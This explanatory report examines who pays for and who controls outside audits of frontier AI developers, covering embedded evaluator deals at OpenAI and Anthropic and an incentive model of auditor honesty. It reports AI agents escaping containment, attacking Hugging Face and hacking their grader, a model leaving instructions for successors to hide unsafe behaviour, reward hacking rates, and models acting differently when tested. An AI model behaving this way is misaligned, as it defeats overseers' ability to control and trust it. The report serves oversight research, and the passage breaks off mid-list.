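# Separating who pays for audits of AI developers from who controls them

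## What does it mean to pay for oversight, and what does it mean to control it?

In outside oversight of AI, people who don't work for a developer (a company that builds AI systems) check what its systems can do and whether it keeps its safety promises. Small nonprofits do much of this work, alongside some consulting firms and government institutes. Today the developer being checked often both pays for the work, by covering salaries and computing power, and controls it, by deciding who does the checking, what they may look at, and what happens to their findings.

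Whoever pays for oversight does not have to control it. When a house buyer applies for a mortgage, for example, the lender can choose the surveyor and receive the report while the buyer pays the bill. Developers, governments and auditors are now trying to settle whether AI oversight should work in a similar way and, if so, who should hold which powers.

### Audits, evaluations and compute oversight

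*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that operate them. Usually researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit, does this for biology. If a model is very capable in biology, its developer can train it to refuse requests that might help someone build a weapon.

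An audit is a formal, systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A qualified party carries it out so that outsiders can trust that the claims are true or that the organisation meets some standard. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff may use it. An auditor would pull the test logs, compare their dates with each model's first internal use, and ask the staff what happened.

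Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The definition excludes a company that tests its own model, because it isn't a third party, and an academic who tests only the public chatbot, because they have no non-public information.

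Compute oversight means monitoring or restricting the use of the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. If a developer claims to have trained a model with a certain amount of computation, an inspector could check the claim against the data centre's chip and power records. That check could form part of an audit, and Brundage and colleagues give a training-compute figure as their example of something to verify. But compute oversight can go further than an audit, which only produces information, because a body that can cut off the chips can stop a training run.

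An auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside body that does this kind of work, though many prefer to call themselves evaluators or assessors.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities.

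In that essay, of 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would adopt the approach too, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* recounts. (OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them and argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.)

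On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor. A CNBC article, reposted by Formosa Deportiva (2026), lists the funding of these third parties among the unanswered questions. Eleven days before the accord, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

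### Five roles

Any scheme of oversight has to fill five roles:

1. The payer supplies the money, staff, computing power or other resources.
2. The appointing body chooses the auditor and sets its mandate.
3. The auditor does the checking.
4. The developer opens its systems and conduct to the audit.
5. The authority that acts on findings can make something happen as a result, such as a repair, a delayed release or a withdrawn model.

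One party can fill several of these five roles at once. Anthropic filled four of them when it brought in Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It was the developer, it chose the auditor, it agreed to fund the work, and it decides what to do with the findings unless a law takes that decision away.

A developer can also appoint an auditor without paying it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI enlisted staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to help work out what had gone wrong, and METR said it took no payment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an older case, in which businesses collectively set up the body that would inspect businesses. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure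 steam boilers. It grew into the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV.

Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank alongside its employees. The comparison holds for access but not for appointment, because the regulator decides which examiners to place in a bank, while Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own.

A developer can also arguably pay an auditor without giving it money, by providing access to unreleased models or free use of its products. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies, but WFAE reports that it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using the companies' products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

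### The levers of control

Control over an audit comes in pieces, and different parties can hold different pieces.

Choosing the auditor is the first step in controlling an audit. Whoever chooses can pass over strict auditors, and the report won't show this. Experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

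Scope is the power to decide which questions the auditor asks and how long it has to answer them. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end it got four days.

An auditor can see only what it is given access to. Even the six METR staff who now work inside Anthropic with company laptops can't look at customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company tells it, and it can rule out serious deception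 by the company only at the highest level. Whoever controls access therefore limits how much anyone can learn from the audit, however honest and well funded the auditor is.

Staffing means choosing who does the work. Reuters reports that, in talks with evaluators, the developers' side has discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and in an organisation that small, such a rule would largely determine who can audit whom.

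A funder can influence an auditor through the prospect of renewed funding, without giving any instructions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the auditor's worry about issuing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking, among other things, that evaluators accept no payment contingent on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A flat fee satisfies that condition, but next year's contract can still depend on this year's findings, even without a written clause.

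Editorial control over publication is the power to decide what the audit report says and whether anyone outside can read it. The terms range from requiring the developer's approval of the whole text to letting the developer redact only narrow categories of information.

The last form of control is the power to give the developer orders, such as to stop a training run, fix a safeguard or hold back a release. Anthropic has kept this power, writing that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Amodei has argued for moving part of it to the state, under a plan in which the people who test models would not give orders. In an earlier essay, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises, he called for qualified third parties to test models and for a government agency with the power to block or pull dangerous ones, much as the US aviation regulator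 does with aircraft.

### Control over the auditor, and direction of the developer

Six of the seven levers (choice, scope, access, staffing, renewal and publication) together amount to control over the auditor. The seventh, giving orders to the developer, is a different kind of power because it directs the company under audit.

Control over an audit and power over the developer can exist separately. A charitable foundation could commission an audit, choose the team, write the questions and edit the report, yet have no power to delay a product. A regulator could ban a model based on tests that it neither paid for nor designed. A rule that payers may not direct the developer would therefore still let a payer hire a pliant auditor and suppress the report. Giving the auditor full operational control (the day-to-day say over what to examine, who examines it, how, and what to report) would not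 settle who may halt a training run.

Paying an auditor is only one way to control it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include both financial and operational independence from the company. An auditor can have the first without the second, because even one that takes no money from a developer needs the developer to give it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", referring to evaluators in general, whoever funds them.

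A payer that controls the auditor may also have some influence over the developer, because a published finding that a model is dangerous could lead customers, insurers or the press to push the developer into a delay that nobody ordered. Unlike an order, this pressure leaves the developer free to dispute the finding and release the model anyway.

### One audit under two sets of payers

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An audit of its safeguards costs $12 million a year. At first, Larkfield pays for it. Later, a government pays $6 million, three rival developers pay $2 million each, and Larkfield pays nothing.

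| Lever | Larkfield pays | A government and three rivals pay |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Larkfield | Moves to whoever signs the new contract |
| Scope | Larkfield, by contract | Moves on paper; Larkfield can still bargain, because it controls access |
| Access | Larkfield | Stays with Larkfield, unless a law compels it to open up |
| Staffing | The auditor, though Larkfield can turn people away | Stays much as it was; the new payers may ask for a say |
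| Renewal of funds | Larkfield | Moves to the four payers |
| Publication | Larkfield, by contract | Moves in part; Larkfield can still demand redactions as a condition of access |
| Orders to the developer | Larkfield | Stays with Larkfield, unless a law gives the government the power |

Paying automatically gives the payers control only over renewal. They usually also control the choice of auditor, the scope and publication because they usually write the contract, but the four could instead give all three powers to an independent board. Paying gives them no control over access or orders, because Larkfield still owns the building and the model when someone else provides the $12 million.

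Suppose the auditor finds that the safeguards fail. If Larkfield is paying, it can ask for softer wording, decline to renew the contract, and release the model on schedule. Under the second arrangement, Larkfield can't cut off the auditor's funding, and neither can any single rival, since a rival that withdraws takes only a sixth of the budget with it, but Larkfield can still release the model on schedule.

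However, the new payers also have interests in the outcome. Larkfield wanted a quick, mild report, while its rivals would benefit from a slow, harsh one and would very much like to read the parts about how the model works. Changing the payers has replaced a bias towards leniency with a possible bias towards harshness, and has added a risk of leaks.

Suppose the four payers, Larkfield's three rivals and the government, also want the right to order Larkfield, by majority vote, to hold back a model that fails its audit. The three rivals could outvote the government and so decide when their competitor may sell its product. A rule against payers directing the company would prevent this. That rule would have made no sense when Larkfield paid for its own audit, because a company directs itself whether or not it pays an auditor. The government would lose little under the rule, since any power it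 has to stop a release comes from statute and doesn't depend on paying for the audit.

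## Who pays for outside evaluations of AI developers today, and who sets the terms?

Developers run most of the safety tests they report, so for most tests they both pay the tester and set the terms. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. It identifies who ran each evaluation cited in the cards and who funds that evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders.

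There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' system cards. Some take money from developers they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, which recur more often than they would by chance.

An evaluator that falls out with one of these funders has few others to turn to, and one foundation's change of strategy could disrupt funding for several evaluators in the same year. But this doesn't show that the funders bias the results. A foundation with no stake in when a model comes out may well be a better source of funding than ten developers that do have a stake. The paper argues for more transparency and a wider base of funders.

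The mapping can only include funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so hidden developer money would make evaluators look more independent than they are. Developers also write the system cards, and tests they didn't request or chose not to cite won't appear there, so the 68% is a rough picture of what developers tell the public about testing. A share of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, since a month of work by an outside team and a test that runs overnight can each count as one evaluation. The internal share shouldn't fall to zero, because a developer that doesn't test its own models is worse than one that does.

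### Refusing the developer's money, or charging for the work

METR refuses developers' money for both its evaluations of models and its reviews of developers' risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access and free tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge customers by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all provided access and tokens, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, which makes the free tokens look a little more like income.

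Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has the opposite policy. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It wants evaluation to grow into a working industry like larger, older ones, and thinks evaluators in such an industry should be paid fairly. Apollo describes this as the arrangement for now and says other mechanisms may become promising once the field has matured.

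Apollo places some restrictions on how it is paid. It won't accept pay that depends on the outcome of its work, a rule that September's open letter also asked evaluators to follow. It refuses other grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't use them to add to the fee. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. But none of these published rules caps the share of Apollo's income that may come from a single developer, so the worry about renewal remains.

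An evaluator that takes no fee can publish a harsh report without losing revenue from the developer. But it needs other funding to pay salaries, and evaluators that refuse developers' money compete for the same few funders identified in the ICML paper. Charging brings in money that grows with the amount of testing, and it makes the company that creates the risk pay to have it checked. The case for Apollo's policy of charging is stronger if developers already have strong influence over evaluators through control of access, because refusing the fee then removes only part of the pressure. If evaluators can get access on firm terms, the fee becomes the main remaining concern, and METR's policy of not charging looks better.

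The startup Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments of AI models itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

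A startup's own money still has to come from somebody, and Gray Swan has commercial relationships in the industry it rates. It developed 12 new safety tests jointly with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. But in Gray Swan's results, Nvidia's models were among the worst open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) for reward hacking. One was also the most vulnerable of all to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Across 15 attacks, the probability of a breach was 94.3%. This is only one case, but it is some evidence that an evaluator can give a business partner a bad grade.

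Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, so ministers can cut their budgets but developers can't. They still need a developer's cooperation to examine its unreleased models, and that cooperation is voluntary unless a law requires it.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture's Faculty is the most conventional commercial one. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. That other business is also a concern, and it may be worth much more than the evaluation fee. For example, a consultant who sells Anthropic's products to clients would have reason to dislike a colleague's damning report. Apollo's ban on side funding addresses a similar danger, but a large consulting firm could hardly adopt it in full without giving up clients. However, a firm of Accenture's size can survive the loss of one customer far more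 easily than a small nonprofit can.

### What an unpaid evaluator still has to accept

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. In a note on independence in the published results, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI had this control over the text even though METR's policy is to take no payment for such work.

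A company that shows outsiders its unreleased technology has good reason to check that they don't publish its trade secrets, but a lawyer can do that. A communications team looks after the company's reputation, and a right to approve the whole post is much broader than a right to remove secrets. METR at least told readers about the condition, so they could discount the report accordingly.

METR accepted this because it needed things OpenAI had. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, a setup guide for outside assessors, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers), which an evaluator can't normally buy as a customer.

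METR's list of model reports shows a similar dependence on developers. METR marks 12 of the 15 reports as partnerships with developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download. METR says it also occasionally tests other models after release without involving their developers, but it needs a developer's permission to test a model before release.

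The developer can also limit evaluators' time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With a month, the three could have read more of the evidence themselves, though more time wouldn't have solved everything, since Greenblatt also said that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together.

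### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

OpenAI says that it has supported independent evaluations of early, unreleased versions of its models since GPT-4, and that it lets outside teams apply their own methods. The GPT-5 evaluations covered topics including long unsupervised tasks, deception, planning biology lab work and offensive hacking.

Until recently, outsiders often got only the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that such tests come too late and couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do the most harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by setting up an unauthorised copy of itself or tampering with its successor.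 Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, according to earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who first gets access to a model just before its release would struggle to discover this kind of behaviour.

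Apollo therefore asked for access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. It warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. In October, METR published its own proposals, which cover the developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

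### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour. Goodfire works on interpretability, which means analysing what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
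| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Its published norms point to a market fee |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | None, under its general policy |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
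| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Unclear |

OpenAI chose all four, and its critics mostly don't object. thezvi calls them good picks and credible partners. Some of them have a history with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. That work gives Apollo unusual expertise, but also a relationship with OpenAI to protect. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He counts the refusal in Goodfire's favour. That's a fair reading, but most auditors haven't recently been a possible takeover target for the company they audit.

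#### What the assessors may examine

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, which means a model undermining its own safety training or controls, or those of its successors. The claims are that training didn't reward models for subversion, that tough tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

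METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second exercise, to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this second exercise would be "less expansive" than the proposal METR had outlined in October.

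In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The researchers will use its findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful and may make OpenAI's models safer, but an audit should produce results that people outside the company can rely on, and an adviser who reports mainly to the client's engineers doesn't provide that.

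#### What they may see

OpenAI says the assessors get access to some of the same internal resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the results of reinforcement learning, including the available reasoning and rewards. But UA.News reports that its access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

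That promise is worth having, but it's hard to enforce. If OpenAI refused to hand over a set of training logs and cited security, Apollo couldn't check whether the real reason was embarrassment without seeing the logs.

Transluce has set out its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw chains of thought, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, and many transcripts from past training and testing. They may ask for more during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

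Transluce also can't choose its embedded staff freely. OpenAI must review and approve each of them beforehand, and it can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, since a company would not want to give a laptop to someone who also works for a competitor. But even though Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI still decides who comes in and what they see, much as it would if the team were on its payroll.

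Transluce also risks losing future access. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details. The six-week pilot begins in early December and ends in January, so Transluce will probably be writing up its findings at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage. An unpaid auditor can worry about losing access, much as a paid one worries about losing a contract. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its report, but it still has a reason to, even though it refused the fee.

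#### Whom they may talk to

Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio.

This rule could do more damage than the limits on documents. The employee an auditor most wants to hear from is often one management wouldn't have put forward, such as an engineer who thinks her team skipped a safety check. Under Apollo's terms, she can't talk substantively with the assessors without her employer knowing, and that will deter many people in her position from coming forward.

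Apollo can publish what it learns from permitted conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an approved engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a week in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, if it had access to them. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't report the outage itself.

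The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from honest mistakes by staff who know only part of a system, and auditors in any field prefer documents to hearsay. But the rule is harder to defend because Apollo cannot access all the documents.

#### What they may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It calls the right to discuss the conditions and limits it works under "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the deal.

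These terms are clearly better than METR's in June. OpenAI now requests cuts on stated grounds instead of approving the entire post, and the evaluator can tell people about the cuts. But if Apollo concludes that training rewarded subversion, and OpenAI has the supporting data removed as confidential, readers have to take Apollo's word for it. OpenAI could then publicly dispute the finding while holding the evidence that would settle the matter.

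Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the text early and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The second restriction is odd given the reasons for embedding evaluators. Apollo's main complaint about older testing was that it missed the dangers of internal use. Transluce will now test at least one internal model, but it can publish results only about models already on the market, even if the pilot's worst result comes from the internal model.

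Transluce gives its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it describes as an independent oversight committee. Executives therefore can't keep the findings from the board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact person at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so nobody outside the OpenAI organisation decides these disputes.

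Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI has agreed different terms with each of the four evaluators, and the standard should help readers compare Transluce's terms with other evaluators'.

### Did OpenAI deliver what Altman promised?

In September, Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company matters only with approved colleagues. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outside researchers what they are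 missing.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say over much of what it covers or set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. According to thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which he reads as an apparent retreat to a weaker promise.

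OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for the safety claims being assessed. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally.

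Raila has a point about standards, since no industry-wide rulebook for embedded evaluators exists. But OpenAI had drafts to work from, and it offered evaluators less than it knew they wanted. Apollo had published its principles at the end of September and METR its proposals in October. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the agreement with METR's version.

The agreements let outsiders work on site with access to source code, training records and unreleased models, which is far more than a week with a finished model. But they fall short of what Altman said in September, and Transluce has said the same about its own access.

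Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the pledge but has drawn a different complaint. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from people at security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but argued that METR's six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will get the same access and the same mass of documents as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

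Krell's objection concerns funding. An evaluator that accepts no fee can assign only as many people as its other funders will support, and METR has to spread a small staff across every developer in the industry. A developer could give evaluators full access and still face little scrutiny if nobody can afford enough staff to use it.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that the change could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect such behavior. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

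The Arabic-language outlet Elbadil gives the fullest account of the exchange in *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). By this account, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of a single model's training. A technical employee at OpenAI answered that this part was the entire training history of "GPT-Next", a frontier model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded on the night of 3 December that the company is committed to safety.

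Apollo and the OpenAI employee could both be right. The full training history of a new frontier model is a lot of material, and it may be the most important thing Apollo could examine. It would give Apollo some evidence on its first claim, about whether training rewarded subversion, at least for that model. But Apollo also agreed to assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and training records alone can't show that because they end when internal use begins. Friar's statement, as Elbadil reports it, doesn't address the scope.

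Apollo complained publicly within weeks, although its norms call for a fee, which makes it the assessor that people who worry about the influence of money would expect to keep quiet. It had secured the right to explain its limits publicly, which allowed it to complain and to warn that its eventual report may be inconclusive, but OpenAI still controlled what Apollo could see.

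## Does the source of an auditor's pay change what the auditor reports?

Apollo criticised OpenAI in public, even though Apollo's norms call for a fee. METR takes no fee but let OpenAI approve a whole post. These two cases can't show how payment usually affects auditors, but there is much more evidence from older kinds of checking, such as pollution audits, bond ratings and audits of company accounts. A simple model of what an auditor stands to gain or lose by telling the truth makes that evidence easier to interpret.

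### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that the client would rather keep quiet. Reporting it adds d to the chance of losing the client, whose future fees are worth F. On average, then, honesty costs the auditor d × F. Hiding the fault is risky too. There is a chance q that somebody discovers the concealment, and the auditor then loses L through lawsuits, a lost licence or the departure of other clients. An auditor who cares only about money hides the fault when:

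d × F > q × L

As an invented example, if d is 0.3, F is $20 million, q is 0.05 and L is $50 million, reporting the fault costs the auditor $6 million on average and hiding it costs $2.5 million. The auditor is therefore $3.5 million better off, on average, hiding it.

If the client instead has no say in whether the auditor gets more work, d is 0. Reporting then costs the auditor nothing, and even a 5% chance of discovery makes honesty the better choice. The client would have to offer a bribe of more than $2.5 million to change the auditor's mind.

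In this model, the source of an auditor's pay matters only if the payer also decides on the auditor's future work. If a developer paid a compulsory fee to a regulator that picked the auditor, d would be 0 even though the developer's money funded the whole audit. A foundation could pay instead, but d would stay high if it funded only auditors that developers like. Another option is to leave the client in charge and make hiding a fault more expensive. With the other numbers unchanged, the auditor reports the fault if q rises above 12% or L rises above $120 million.

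A funder who wants alarming findings creates the opposite bias. Suppose the $20 million comes from a foundation that campaigns about AI risk, and the auditor thinks a reassuring report would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the grant. Inventing or exaggerating a fault would then protect $6 million in expected funding, the same amount that hiding a fault protected in the earlier example.

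A game theory model in *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) gives another reason not to pay auditors only for the faults they find. In the model, AI companies buy services from private regulators to show that they meet government safety targets. The model suggests that if regulators earn rewards only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies will probably learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking, which discourages regulators from developing better methods. This result is theoretical and doesn't come from observing real regulators.

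The simple model also treats bias as a calculation, but people can lean towards a client without calculating anything. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. The researchers deceived some of them into thinking they were working for the prosecution, and others into thinking they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, and the largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary.)

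The researchers paid all the experts, so the actual source of the money can't explain the gap. The experts apparently leaned towards the side they thought they were on. The effect may be weaker in an audit, because court experts know they have a side, while auditors are supposed to be neutral.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

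Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that these audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings. The audits were unreliable even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row. Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate in a similar way, but Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation isn't enough by itself.

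The sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
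- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
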